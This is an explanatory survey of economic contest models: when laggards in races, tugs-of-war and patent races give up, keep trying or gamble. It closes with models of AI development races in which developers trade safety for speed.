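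An organiser can also handicap the leader. In *Biasing Dynamic Contests Between Ex-Ante Symmetric Players*, Barbieri and Serena (2022) found that total effort in a race to two wins with lottery stages is highest if each unit of the laggard's effort counts as three in the second stage, which exactly offsets the leader's larger stake. The laggard then wins the second stage half the time, and both players put a third more effort into that stage than they would without the handicap. But total effort over the whole race rises only from 0.64 to 0.69, because the players know that the first winner will face a handicap. This makes getting ahead less valuable, so each player's first-stage effort falls from 0.164 to 0.094.

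### The tug-of-war

In a race, each stage brings the finish closer, whoever wins that stage. In a tug-of-war, a win by the laggard cancels one of the leader's wins, so the contest can go on indefinitely. This might seem to give the laggard more hope, since it always has time to recover.

A tug-of-war gives the laggard little hope if the stages are all-pay auctions. Konrad and Kovenock (2005), in *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War*, found that the players concentrate their effort on at most two neighbouring positions, which they call tipping states. Equal players fight in the middle. Once one of them wins there, the other stops fighting, even if the leader still has many stages to go, because a win would only take the laggard back to the hard fight in the middle. When the players are unequal, where the tipping states lie depends on the players' relative strength, their distances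 from victory and how much they discount the future.

The result changes if losing is worse than winning is good. Konrad describes a case, based on work by the economist Preston McAfee, in which neither player may ever try to win. Suppose that victory is worth 60, defeat means a loss of 100, and staying near the middle brings no gain or loss. If player A gets within one step of victory, A is fighting for 60 and B is fighting to avoid a loss of 100. In an all-pay auction the player with the smaller stake expects to gain nothing, so A has no reason to get that close. B would expect to lose 60, including what B spends on the fight, and so wants to avoid that position. The contest can therefore stay near the middle forever, with both players spending nothing. Konrad attributes this peace to discouragement too, but here the discouraged player is the one closer to winning.

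### How much of the prize do the players spend?

Economists measure the intensity of a contest by its rent dissipation, which is the players' expected total effort divided by the value of the prize. "Rent" here means the value of the prize before subtracting what the players spend to win it. If two firms spend a total of $63 million competing for a patent worth $100 million, they dissipate 63% of the rent and keep 37% as expected profit. At full dissipation, their expected profit is zero.

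Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, examined how this ratio changes as contests become very long. They allow many rules for winning a stage, including the lottery, as long as luck plays some part. They first proved that players never spend the whole prize in a contest that can end after a finite number of stages. The share they are guaranteed to keep is only 1/64 in a race to three wins with lottery stages, and it shrinks towards zero as the contest gets longer. The proof therefore does not rule out that players in a very long tug-of-war spend almost the whole prize.

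They don't, because the laggard gives up long before the end. Each win increases the leader's stake relative to the laggard's, so the next win becomes more likely. Applied to lottery stages, the formula of Deng and colleagues gives the following:

| Leader's advantage | Leader's spending for each dollar the laggard spends | Laggard's chance of winning the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| One win | $4.37 | 19% |
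| Two wins | $45 | 2% |
| Three wins | about $4,000 | about 1 in 4,000 |

These figures are the same whether the winner needs a lead of four or four hundred. The laggard always makes some effort under the lottery rule, but the leader's chance of winning the whole contest approaches certainty as its lead grows, however far away the finish is. A player who needs four hundred net wins therefore effectively has to win the first three. Equal players together spend about 63% of the prize for any required lead of three or more, which matches the limit that Klumpp and Polborn found for long races.

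### Leads that do not last

Deng and colleagues trace the discouragement to a property of both races and tugs-of-war that they call exchangeability, meaning that the number of each player's wins matters but their order does not. A win in the first stage therefore counts as much after fifty stages as it did at the time. Leads can grow without limit, and players who are behind know this.

In another kind of race, the prize goes to the first player to win *K* stages in a row, so a single win by the laggard wipes out the leader's streak. If *K* is three, a player who has won two stages and then lost one is behind, despite having won more stages than their rival. Winning still makes the leader stronger relative to the laggard, but a streak of a given length gives a smaller advantage as *K* grows. When *K* is very large, a player who has just lost ten stages in a row still wins the contest almost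 half the time, and the players together spend almost as much as the prize is worth.

An outside event can also erase a lead. Deng and colleagues model a tug-of-war that has a fixed chance of returning to its starting position after each stage. Even a small chance brings total spending close to the value of the prize if the required lead is large. The leader then needs a long run of success without a reset, while the laggard only has to hold on until the next one.

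Deng and colleagues' last model, the iterated incumbency contest, is meant for markets with changing technology. One firm begins as the incumbent. In each round, conditions may change, and if they do, the two firms compete for the incumbent's place in a contest that strongly favours the incumbent. The firm that holds the place after the last round wins the prize. The challenger will probably lose any particular contest, but over many rounds it will almost certainly win one, and so will the firm it displaces. They cite Nokia, Kodak and Blockbuster, which dominated feature phones, photographic film and video rental until the technology changed. They chose these examples after the incumbents had fallen, and they don't estimate how often such changes occur or how large a lead survives them.

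A laggard that stays in the contest can still be in a poor position. Deng and colleagues prove that total effort comes close to the value of the prize only if each player is almost certain to reach a point where it can expect almost no profit. Equal players whose total effort nearly matches the prize must also expect almost no profit at the start. They would do better in an ordinary tug-of-war, where an early loser soon gives up and both avoid the effort of a long fight.

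## Races in which the laggard keeps trying

A laggard gives up most readily when its rival can see the score, when a win would only draw the laggard level and leave both sides competing hard, and when nobody earns anything before the finish. Economists have changed these assumptions one at a time. In some of the new models the laggard quits later, in others it never quits, and in a few it works harder than the leader.

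### Overtaking and hidden progress

Fudenberg and colleagues showed why even a tiny lead can end a race. Suppose that two firms pay for research every month, that experience raises a firm's chance of a discovery, and that a firm needs two years of experience before it can expect to break even against a rival that never quits. One firm started a month earlier. If both continue, the leader reaches the two-year mark first and will certainly stay from then on. The follower, with only 23 months of experience, would lose money by continuing, so it quits. Both firms can work this out at the start, so the follower doesn't begin.

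This argument fails when the follower can get ahead. In a second model, each firm must make a preliminary invention before it can work on the patent itself. A less experienced follower may get lucky and make the preliminary invention first, which can force the leader out. Depending on the costs and the prize, the follower drops out at the start, competes for a limited time, or stays until the discovery. Even in the last case, it quits if the leader makes the preliminary invention before the follower has gathered much experience. The follower's prospects can also worsen as it waits, because after a certain point the leader has enough experience to stay even if the follower makes the preliminary invention first.

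In the third model, progress doesn't depend on luck, but each firm learns of its rival's progress one period late. In each period, a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 8 and two steps cost 20. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the leader takes one step, the follower can tie by taking two, and a tie gives each firm an even chance of the patent. If the leader always took two steps, the follower would quit, and then the leader would prefer to take one. In equilibrium, both firms therefore choose at random, with the leader taking one step 40% of the time and the follower quitting 76% of the time.

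A follower two steps behind always quits. Sprinting could at most bring it to one step behind, which is worth nothing on average because the leader sprints often enough to cancel the gain. A more valuable patent doesn't change this, but it makes both firms work harder when they are one step apart. If the firms learn of each other's progress twice as fast, the follower competes only when it is at most half a step behind. As the delay shrinks to nothing, any lead again ends the race.

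A more recent model also shows that secrecy can keep a laggard going. *Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2025) studies a research contest with a deadline and a prize for the first player to make two breakthroughs. The leader has already made one but tends to put off work, and the chaser has made none. The chaser gives up if it has made no breakthrough by a certain date. If the organiser announces the chaser's first breakthrough, the leader gets to work sooner, which makes that breakthrough less valuable to the chaser. If the organiser keeps it secret, the chaser keeps trying for at least as long as it would with an announcement, and possibly longer.

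### Leads that help or hinder the laggard's work

In a lottery contest, the leader's spending makes the laggard's spending less effective. If two firms each spend $10 million, another million raises a firm's chance of winning by 2.4 percentage points. If its rival spends $30 million instead, the extra million adds only 1.8 points. Sorokin and Matros (*Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, 2026) call this suppression and show that it occurs in every Tullock contest, however much luck affects the outcome. In the opposite case, which they call empowerment, extra effort by the player who is spending more makes the other player's effort more effective.

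Patent law can decide whether the laggard gives up or keeps trying. With strong patents, the higher-spending firm's extra research closes off lines of work to its rival. With weak patents, the results spread through imitation, reverse engineering and staff who change jobs, so the rival's own research becomes more productive. A trailing AI developer that copies a leader's methods benefits in the same way.

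In Sorokin and Matros's contest model, a single number, *a*, sets the direction and strength of the effect. Positive values mean suppression and negative values mean empowerment. Suppose one firm unexpectedly doubles its equilibrium spending. With the values they use for their graphs, the other firm's best reply is to cut its own spending by 26% under moderate suppression (*a* = 1) and to raise it by 11% under empowerment (*a* = −2).

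But empowerment doesn't make the contest more intense. Both firms spend about a quarter less in equilibrium with *a* = −2 than with *a* = 1, because pulling ahead is worth less when it also helps the rival. Sorokin and Matros also point out that their model is static. "Leading" means spending more at that moment, and nobody accumulates a lead, so their results describe how a laggard reacts to being outspent but don't show how large a lead would make it quit. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* reports a laboratory experiment in which players can fall behind. Players invested more after benefiting from spillovers, but followers still invested less on average than leaders or tied players.

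A lead can also reduce the leader's own incentive to work. In most multi-stage races, a firm's past work counts only through the stages it has finished. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) instead lets a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment depend on both its current research and its stock of knowledge from earlier research, which may fade as staff leave. A laggard can therefore make the discovery at any time without first completing the stages its rival has finished.

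In one model of a patent race, a firm tends to cut its research as its own knowledge grows, and the follower eventually works harder than the leader. Suppose the patent is worth 100, the leader's position is already worth 60, and the follower's is worth 20. A discovery today would gain the leader 40 and the follower 80. The leader can also rely on its existing knowledge, which may produce the discovery even if it does little new research.

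The leader may still work harder early in the race if knowledge has increasing returns, meaning that each new piece is worth more to a firm that already knows a lot. Doraszelski's model also produces some discouragement, because a firm with little knowledge does less research when its rival's knowledge grows, while a firm with a lot of knowledge does more. In his simulations, these reactions are weaker than the leader's tendency to ease off.

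Doraszelski offered his model as a better fit for cases such as Intel's response to Transmeta, a small chipmaker that introduced a low-power processor in 2000. Intel promised to match the chip's power consumption by the first half of 2001. But he assumed that the first unit of research costs almost nothing and that a firm pays no fixed cost to stay in the race, so a follower in his model always does some research. The model can show a laggard working harder than the leader, but it cannot show when a laggard would quit.

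### Wins that make the next win easier

Salespeople who win one competition may get better territories for the next, and researchers who win one grant may find it easier to win another. Such contests have a prize in every round, and an early win also brings an advantage later. Three Norwegian economists studied contests of this kind in two working papers.

*Motivating over Time* (Clark, Nilssen and Sand, 2012) models two players who start out equal and compete in two lottery contests, each with the same prize. The winner of the first can produce effort at a lower cost in the second. If each prize is worth 100 and winning halves the cost of effort, each player exerts 33 units of effort in the first contest, compared with 25 if winning brought no advantage. In the second, the winner raises its effort to 44 and the loser reduces effort to 22. Total effort is higher than it would be without the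 advantage, although the loser is discouraged.

They then let one player start with lower costs. The advantage from winning the first round could let the laggard catch up or put the leader even further ahead. If the laggard's initial disadvantage is small, the catching-up effect dominates, and a larger win advantage raises its total effort. If the initial disadvantage is large, the discouragement effect dominates, and a larger win advantage lowers the laggard's total effort.

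Solving their model for a first win that halves the winner's costs gives these results for the laggard:

| Leader's initial cost, as a share of the laggard's | Laggard's total effort if winning brings no advantage | Laggard's total effort if winning halves costs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49.9 | 65.7 |
| 20% | 27.8 | 25.8 |

In *Keep on Fighting*, Clark, Nilssen and Sand (2014) replaced the lotteries with a longer series of all-pay auctions between players of equal ability. Each win gives a player a head start in all later rounds. As in a single auction, the head start reduces the leader's effort more than the laggard's. But the leader also has more to gain from winning a round, because a larger lead helps it win future prizes, and this discourages only the laggard. This second effect weakens as fewer rounds remain.

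With *T* rounds in all, the laggard spends more than the leader in round *t*, on average, if and only if

*T* − *t* < *vM*/(*v* − *Ms*),

where *v* is the prize in each round, *M* is the leader's number of wins minus the laggard's, and *s* is the head start from each win. So the laggard outspends the leader when it is far behind or when few rounds remain. Suppose that there are eight rounds with a prize of 100 in each, that every win brings a head start of 5, and that one player loses every time:

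| Round | Head start | Leader spends | Laggard spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 45.1 | 31.2 |
| 4 | 15 | 36.1 | 34.9 |
| 5 | 20 | 32.0 | 36.9 |
| 6 | 25 | 28.1 | 39.1 |
| 8 | 35 | 21.1 | 43.9 |

After seven defeats in a row, the laggard spends twice as much as the leader and has a 44% chance of winning the last round. It expects to break even in every round.

In the 2012 paper, a far-behind laggard spends less than it would if winning brought no later advantage, while in the 2014 paper it spends more than the leader does in the same round. These results are compatible because they compare the laggard's effort with different things. In the 2014 paper, Clark and colleagues also keep the head start from each win small enough that the total head start never reaches the value of a round's prize. Without that limit, a laggard facing a head start as large as the prize would spend nothing, as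 in a single all-pay auction.

Whether laggards keep trying depends a great deal on the prize in each round. *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests* (Klein and Schmutzler, 2021) reports an experiment in which each contest had its own small prize, and laggards worked harder than leaders who had made the same effort in the first contest. Laggards were intimidated when there was one large prize that also depended on past performance.

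### When losing is good news

A firm that loses the first stage of a race learns that its rival is ahead, but it may also learn that the prize is worth having. Beccuti and Möller studied a race to two wins with lottery stages, in which the prize is either valuable or worthless. Each player privately sees a good or bad sign about the prize's value. A bad sign appears only if the prize is worthless, so a player who sees one spends nothing. Players see who wins each stage but not how much the other spends.

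A player who saw a good sign, made an effort and lost knows that their rival also saw a good sign, because a rival who had seen a bad one would have made no effort and could not have won. The winner learns less, because the loser may have been trying or may have known that the prize was worthless. The laggard is therefore more confident than the leader that the prize has value.

Suppose the prize is worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability, and a player sees a bad sign half the time when it is worthless. If both players see good signs, their efforts are:

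| | Signs public | Signs private |
|---|---|---|
| Each player, first stage | 13.1 | 10.3 |
| Leader, second stage | 11.3 | 9.3 |
| Laggard, second stage | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Laggard's chance of levelling the score | 25% | 32% |

Private information thus makes the laggard try a little harder and the leader try less. Players also put less effort into the first stage, because being ahead is worth less. Averaged over all possible signs, total effort still rises by about 7%. Beccuti and Möller attribute the rise to the contest's multiple stages, because in a single-stage version total effort is the same whether the signs are public or private. With several stages, private signs bring the laggard's effort closer to the leader's, so the players reach the deciding stage more often.

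In this 2020 version of the model, the laggard still always spends less than the leader, and its chance of levelling the score is only 32% even with the most favourable quality of information. The version that Beccuti and Möller published in 2025 includes cases in which laggards become more motivated than leaders and the fight lasts a long time. The laggard is encouraged only if it is unsure what the prize is worth and cannot see its rival's spending. If both sides already agree on the prize's value, losing a stage only discourages the laggard.

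### Races without a finishing line

Many technology companies compete in a perpetual race, which no one wins for good. They release one generation of products after another, and the leader earns more for as long as it stays ahead. A laggard that loses one generation can still hope to win the next.

*R&D, Marketing, and the Success of Next-Generation Products* (Ofek and Sarvary, 2003) models a market in which the firm that succeeds in one period earns higher profits and has an advantage in developing the next generation of products. Clark and colleagues summarised the results in 2012. If the leader's advantage is in research, it invests more to keep its position. If its advantage is reputation, such as a well-known brand or good relations with distributors, it invests less than its followers, and one of them may overtake it. As the leader's reputation advantage grows, the followers' research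 effort first rises and then falls.

A race without an end can also discourage the laggard. In the 2014 model of Clark and colleagues, an early lead is more valuable when more rounds remain, because each win helps in every later round. With the same prize of 100 and head start of 5 per win, the player who lost the first round spends 45 in the second if the series has three rounds, 31 if it has eight and 18 if it has twenty. The leader spends 45 in all three cases.

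Leaders may also try to make catching up more expensive. *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail* (Piazza and Zheng, 2019) models an economy in which a follower's innovation costs rise with its technological distance from the leader, because an advanced leader is harder to overtake without using its patented knowledge. Leaders in the model innovate to widen that distance. Whether a perpetual race encourages a laggard therefore depends on whether the leader's advantage fades or builds up between generations.

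The table lists the models by the assumption that affects the laggard and gives the lead at which the laggard quits. In several models, no lead makes it quit, sometimes because of how the modelers set up the costs.

| Assumption | Effect on the laggard | Lead at which it quits |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is visible and overtaking is impossible | Quits at once if the race cannot pay for two firms | Any lead |
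| A lucky preliminary invention can put the laggard ahead | May compete for a time or until the discovery | One stage, if the leader completes it early; any lead if costs are high enough |
| Each firm sees its rival's progress one period late | Sometimes sprints when one step behind | Two steps; less if news travels faster |
| The laggard's first breakthrough stays secret | Never stops earlier than if it were public | Stops at a set date without a breakthrough |
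| The leader's research spills over | Spends more when its rival outspends it | None: the model has no accumulated leads |
| Past research keeps adding to the chance of discovery | Eventually works harder than the leader | None: a little research costs almost nothing |
| Winning a lottery contest lowers later costs | Total effort rises if the initial disadvantage is small and falls if it is large | None: under the lottery rule the first dollar is worth spending |
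| Each all-pay round has a prize, and wins bring head starts | Outspends the leader when far behind or near the end | A head start equal to the round's prize |
| Players have private signs of the prize's value | Spends more than it would if the signs were public | None, unless its own sign shows that the prize is worthless |
| Product generations follow one another, and the leader's advantage is reputation | Outspends the leader; effort rises and then falls as the advantage grows | No fixed lead |

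## Quitting or gambling: the choice of a laggard who can take risks

A laggard can also gamble, which economists call variance-seeking, but most of the models so far leave out this option. For example, a football team that is losing in the last minute can send its goalkeeper forward for a corner kick, which makes a goal at either end more likely.

### Why spread-out results help the player who is behind

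Suppose a player using its normal method finishes ten points behind on average, and the final margin follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points. The player wins about 2% of the time. A riskier method leaves the player thirteen points behind on average but raises the standard deviation to twenty points, so the player wins 26% of the time. The player also loses by more than thirty points about one time in five, which almost never happened with the normal method, but losing by thirty points is no worse than losing by one.

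The leader has the opposite incentive. With a ten-point lead, it wins 98% of the time using the normal method but would win only 64% using the riskier one.

The laggard has less reason to gamble if some defeats are worse than others, or if losers also get something. In *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (2021), players choose when to stop gambling. They gamble longest when the winner takes everything and stop soonest when everyone gets the same prize.

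A laggard can also gain by working differently from the leader. Suppose the leader's approach works 60% of the time. If the laggard copies it, the two succeed or fail together, so the gap never closes. If the laggard instead tries an unrelated approach that works only 30% of the time, there is a 12% chance that it succeeds and the leader fails. The laggard may therefore prefer the worse approach, although on average it will fall further behind.

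### Models in which staying in costs nothing

Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, modelled an endless race in which each player chooses between a technology with steady results and one with variable results. He gave conditions under which the leader plays safe and the laggard takes the risk, which matches the idea from sports that the laggard has nothing to lose.

Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, studied a contest in which a single number measures how far one player is ahead. Players choose how much this number swings but can't change its average movement. Each continuously earns a payoff that rises with its lead, between a floor and a ceiling. Patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. Near the floor, a player has little more to lose and a lot to gain, and near the ceiling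 the opposite is true. An impatient player cares mainly about payoffs close to its present position, so the floor may not affect its choice. Anderson and Cabral also found a condition under which both players choose risk, so a competitor that gambles is not necessarily behind.

Seel and Strack (2012), in *Gambling in Contests*, used casino tournaments as their example. Each player starts with a stack of chips and gambles for as long as she likes without seeing the other stacks, but must stop if she runs out of chips. The player with the largest stack wins.

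Suppose the games are fair, and one player starts with 100 chips and the other with 50. If neither gambled, the leader would always win, so the laggard has to gamble. In equilibrium she plays until she has either 100 chips or none, with equal probability, and if she reaches 100 she plays as the leader does. The leader has to gamble too, because a laggard who knew that the leader would stop at 100 could stop at 101. The laggard wins one time in four. She still gambles if she starts with 10 chips, although she then goes bankrupt nine times in ten and wins one time in twenty.

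Players in this model gamble even when the games lose them money on average. Their losses are largest when the games are only slightly unfavourable, because worse games make them stop sooner. For two players with equal stacks, Seel and Strack's formula gives a largest average loss of about 9% of the starting stack. A laggard loses a larger share of her stack, because she takes more risk to make up for her poor start.

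These three models cannot show discouragement, because a laggard saves no effort by quitting. In the models of Cabral and of Anderson and Cabral, players choose only how much risk to take. In Seel and Strack's, a player can stop at any time, but gambling takes no effort. To see whether a laggard would rather quit than gamble, we need a model in which competing takes effort.

### When effort has a cost

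*Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) models players who each choose their effort and can add any randomness to their result, as long as it leaves the average unchanged and never takes the result below zero. Whether players gamble depends on how the cost of effort rises.

Suppose a player wants a result of 20 half the time and 80 the other half. It can toss a coin to decide whether to put in 20 or 80 units of effort, or it can put in 50 units and choose a risky design that is equally likely to produce 20 or 80. If *x* units of effort cost *x*²/100, each unit costs more than the last. The coin toss then costs 34 on average and the risky design costs 25, so the player gambles on the risky design. If *x* units cost 5√*x*, each unit costs less than the last. The coin toss then costs about 33.5 on average and the risky design about 35.4, so the player prefers the coin toss.

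Gambling can also replace effort. Suppose two players compete for a prize of 100, at a cost of *x*²/100 for *x* units of effort. If they can't gamble, each puts in 67 units on average and expects no profit. If they can, each puts in 50 and expects a profit of 25. Seel and Strack describe a 2002 model by the economist Hvide in which players can raise their variance for free but can improve their average result only through effort. These players choose as much variance as they can and make little effort.

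Kim and colleagues assume that the players are identical, so nobody is behind, but the same kind of gamble could help a laggard. Suppose the leader has a head start of 200 and adds nothing to it, and the prize is still 100. Drawing level through effort alone would cost the laggard 400, so without a gamble it quits. But it can put in 25 units of effort, at a cost of 6.25, and choose a gamble that gets just past 200 one time in eight. That gamble is worth 12.5 on average, so the laggard gains by staying in. If every unit of effort cost 1, the same gamble would cost 25 and the laggard would quit. The gamble therefore keeps it in the contest only because the first units of effort cost little. A leader that expected the gamble might add some effort, which would make the gamble less valuable.

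A laggard can be discouraged and gamble at the same time. In the two-stage innovation race of *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the follower invests less than the leader and is more likely to choose a riskier path that requires the same effort on average.

Competitors may also choose different risks for reasons unrelated to their position. In *Endogenous technology choice in contests* (2026), players choose between an old technology with a certain return on effort and a new one whose return is uncertain but the same on average. In equilibrium, some but never all players adopt the new technology.

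### A laggard that can work safely, gamble or leave

Liu's *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) combines costly effort, gambling and exit in one model. Two players can see each other's progress, and each pays a running cost while it stays in the race. Safe work brings steady progress, while the risky move brings variable progress that may be better or worse on average. The leader may succeed and win the prize at any moment, but the follower can't succeed until it has caught up. A player that leaves can't return.

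In equilibrium, the follower gambles until the gap reaches a certain size and then quits. It never works safely while behind, because the leader could also work safely, which would keep the gap the same and waste the follower's effort. It therefore gambles even if the risky move is much worse on average than safe work.

The gap at which it quits depends mainly on two comparisons: the prize against the cost of staying in, and the gap against the power of the gamble. Suppose that the risky move is exactly as good on average as safe work, and that the players don't discount the future. Solving Liu's equations for this case gives these results:

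| Prize, as a multiple of the cost of staying in until the leader's expected success | Gap at which the follower quits, as a multiple of the gamble's typical swing over that time |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 3.3 |

With a bigger prize, the follower keeps competing at larger gaps, but a fifty-fold increase in the prize makes the gap at which it quits only about five and a half times as large. The follower also quits sooner if the risky move is worse on average or less variable. If the risky move has no variance, the follower quits as soon as it is behind, as in the ε-preemption of the early patent-race models. A faster race has a mixed effect, because the follower pays for less time but also has less time to catch up.

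The leader sometimes gambles too, when the follower is close to quitting. This happens if the risky move is somewhat better than safe work on average, but not by enough to tempt a leader with no rival. A lucky result would end the contest at once, and an unlucky one would do little harm because the leader is so far ahead.

In Liu's model, a player whose gamble fails only loses ground, but a competitor who takes a risk may also crash a car or injure himself. *Optimal Strategies in a Sequential Contest with Failures* (Pannunzio, Shaffer and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of loss. One player attempts a level of effort, and the other sees whether the attempt succeeds before deciding what to do. The harder a player tries, the more likely the attempt is to fail, and a player who fails incurs a penalty.

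If the first attempt succeeds, the second player either tries to match it or gives up. They give up when their chance of failing is more than 1/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the loss from failing divided by the gain from winning. If they would lose nothing by failing, they will try anything within their ability. If the loss equals the gain, they give up when they are more likely to fail than succeed. If the loss is four times the gain, they give up when their chance of failing is more than 20%.

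Only some of these models allow a laggard to give up:

| Model | Does competing have a cost? | Can a laggard quit? | Who gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabral | No | No | The laggard, under certain conditions |
| Anderson and Cabral | No | No | A patient player that is far enough behind; under a further condition, both players |
| Seel and Strack | No | It can stop, but saves nothing by doing so | Both players, the laggard more |
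| Kim and colleagues | Yes | Nobody is behind | Every player, if each unit of effort costs more than the last |
| Liu | Yes | Yes | The follower at every gap until it quits, and sometimes the leader |
| Pannunzio and colleagues | Only if a player fails | Yes | The second player, if its risk of failure is low enough |

### Careful work, careless work or quitting

A laggard may gamble by cutting corners on safety. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the gap affects this choice.

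A firm is competing for a prize of 100 and is behind by a gap *g*. It has three options:

- Careful work wins with probability 0.5e^(−*g*) and costs 10.
- Careless work wins with probability 0.5e^(−*g*/2) and costs 14, which includes the firm's own expected losses from accidents.
- Quitting costs nothing and wins nothing.

Careless work gives the firm the chance that careful work would give it at half the gap. The expected profits are:

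| Gap | Careful work | Careless work | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | Careful |
| 0.5 | 20.3 | 24.9 | Careless |
| 1 | 8.4 | 16.3 | Careless |
| 2 | −3.2 | 4.4 | Careless |
| 3 | −7.5 | −2.8 | Quit |

To find the turning points, let *x* = e^(−*g*/2). Careful work earns 50*x*² − 10 and careless work earns 50*x* − 14. Careless work is better when 50(*x* − *x*²) is more than 4, which first happens at a gap of about 0.18. Careless work stops being profitable when 50*x* falls to 14, at a gap of about 2.55.

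If the firm could only work carefully, it would quit at a gap of about 1.61. Because it can also cut corners, it stays in the contest up to a gap of 2.55. Between those two gaps, an effective safety rule would make it quit rather than work carefully. The option to cut corners is worth most at a gap of about 1.39, where careless work earns 11 and careful work earns 2.5.

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

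| Change | Careful work | Careless work | Quits at |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Up to 0.18 | 0.18 to 2.55 | 2.55 |
| The prize is 1,000 | Up to 0.02 | 0.02 to 7.15 | 7.15 |
| Both kinds of work cost 10 more | Up to 0.18 | 0.18 to 1.47 | 1.47 |
| Careless work closes a tenth of the gap instead of half | Up to 1.61 | Never | 1.61 |
| Careless work costs 30 | Up to 1.61 | Never | 1.61 |
| Careless work costs 6, because other people bear the accidents | Never | 0 to 4.24 | 4.24 |

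With a prize of 1,000, the firm cuts corners at almost every gap, because an extra cost of 4 is small next to the prize. It keeps competing even when its chance of winning is 1.4%. If careless work costs more than 22.5, the firm never chooses it.

The last row covers the case where 8 of the original 14 was the expected loss from accidents and other people now bear that loss. Careless work is then cheaper for the firm than careful work and more likely to win, so the firm never works carefully and keeps competing at much larger gaps.

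### What decides between quitting and gambling

In the example, corner-cutting is most attractive at middling gaps. A firm that is close to the leader has almost as good a chance with careful work, which costs less. A firm that is very far behind can't expect to recover its costs by either method. Between these extremes, a laggard is more likely to quit than to gamble when:

- **The prize is modest.** Liu's follower also quits sooner when the prize is small compared with the running cost.
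- **Staying in is expensive.** A laggard that can continue cheaply on a small scale may keep a long shot going at any gap.
- **The gamble is unlikely to close the gap.** In Liu's model, this depends on how far the risky move can carry the follower before the leader succeeds.
- **The laggard bears its own accidents.** If the harm falls on other people, the laggard has no reason of its own to count it.

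Only some of these results hold if the chances of winning vary differently with the gap. Careless work peaks at middling gaps only if it loses less of its chance of winning than careful work does as the gap grows. If careless work instead multiplies the chance of winning by 1.5 at every gap and costs 18, the firm cuts corners up to a gap of 1.14, works carefully from 1.14 to 1.61, and then quits. The order reverses because raising a small chance of winning by half is not worth the extra cost of 8. Evidence on what careless work achieves at different gaps would help to decide between these versions. Sports such as weightlifting, in which athletes choose how much to attempt, provide some.

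The firm eventually quits because its chance of winning falls towards zero while the cost stays the same. If careless work always had at least a 20% chance of winning, perhaps because a new idea could make the leader's progress irrelevant, the firm would expect to earn at least 6 however far behind it was, and it would never quit. Patent-race models include this possibility, known as leapfrogging.

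How much a larger prize delays quitting also depends on how the chance of winning with careless work falls as the gap grows. In the example, a prize ten times as large raises the quitting gap from 2.55 to 7.15. If careless work instead won with probability 0.5/(1 + *g*/2), which falls more slowly at large gaps, the same increase would raise the quitting gap from about 5 to about 69. A larger prize delays quitting in both versions, but the example cannot show by how much in a real contest.

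The example also holds the leader's behaviour fixed. A leader that sees a rival cutting corners may do the same to protect its lead, or it may be far enough ahead to stay careful. If the rival quits, the leader may slow down. In models of AI races, both sides choose how much safety work to do.

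## Models of AI races with a leader and a laggard

In most of the contests discussed so far, a player who takes a risk and fails harms only itself. Researchers who model the race to build advanced AI assume instead that one developer's accident could ruin all the others, including any that have given up. Most also let each developer trade safety for speed, so a lead affects how much risk both sides take as well as whether the laggard keeps going.

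### How a lead affects the leader's safety

Many of these models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In that model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

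A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. Armstrong and his co-authors call *e* enmity. If *e* is 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, it doesn't mind who wins.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team.

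Suppose that enmity is 0.5 and the two best teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.7. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, it would score 0.5. The second team could beat that by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, which would give it almost a 20% chance of success. Letting the leader win would be worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to the second team, so it would overtake. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.2. To overtake now, the second team would have to cut its safety below 0.1, which would be worth less to it than letting the leader win (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1).

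The chance of disaster depends on the lead as follows:

| Leader's lead | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

A large lead makes the race safe because the laggard could win only by being so reckless that winning would not be worth it. This is the model's closest equivalent to the discouragement effect. The laggard cannot quit, and it would gain nothing by quitting, because neither capability nor carelessness lowers a losing team's payoff.

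Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a promise by every firm to donate part of its profits to good causes if it wins. If the firms value those causes as much as their own profits, a promise to donate half the prize halves the effective enmity. With a lead of 0.25 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster then falls from 75% to 50%. The laggard has less to gain by overtaking, so the leader can be more careful.

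### When information raises the risk

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. With two teams and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
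| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A larger µ means capability matters more in the race relative to corner-cutting. The race is safest when no team knows its own or its rivals' capability. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains from a small cut in safety only if the race is almost level, but the cut makes every victory more dangerous. A leader that can see a rival close behind, however, has to cut its safety a lot.

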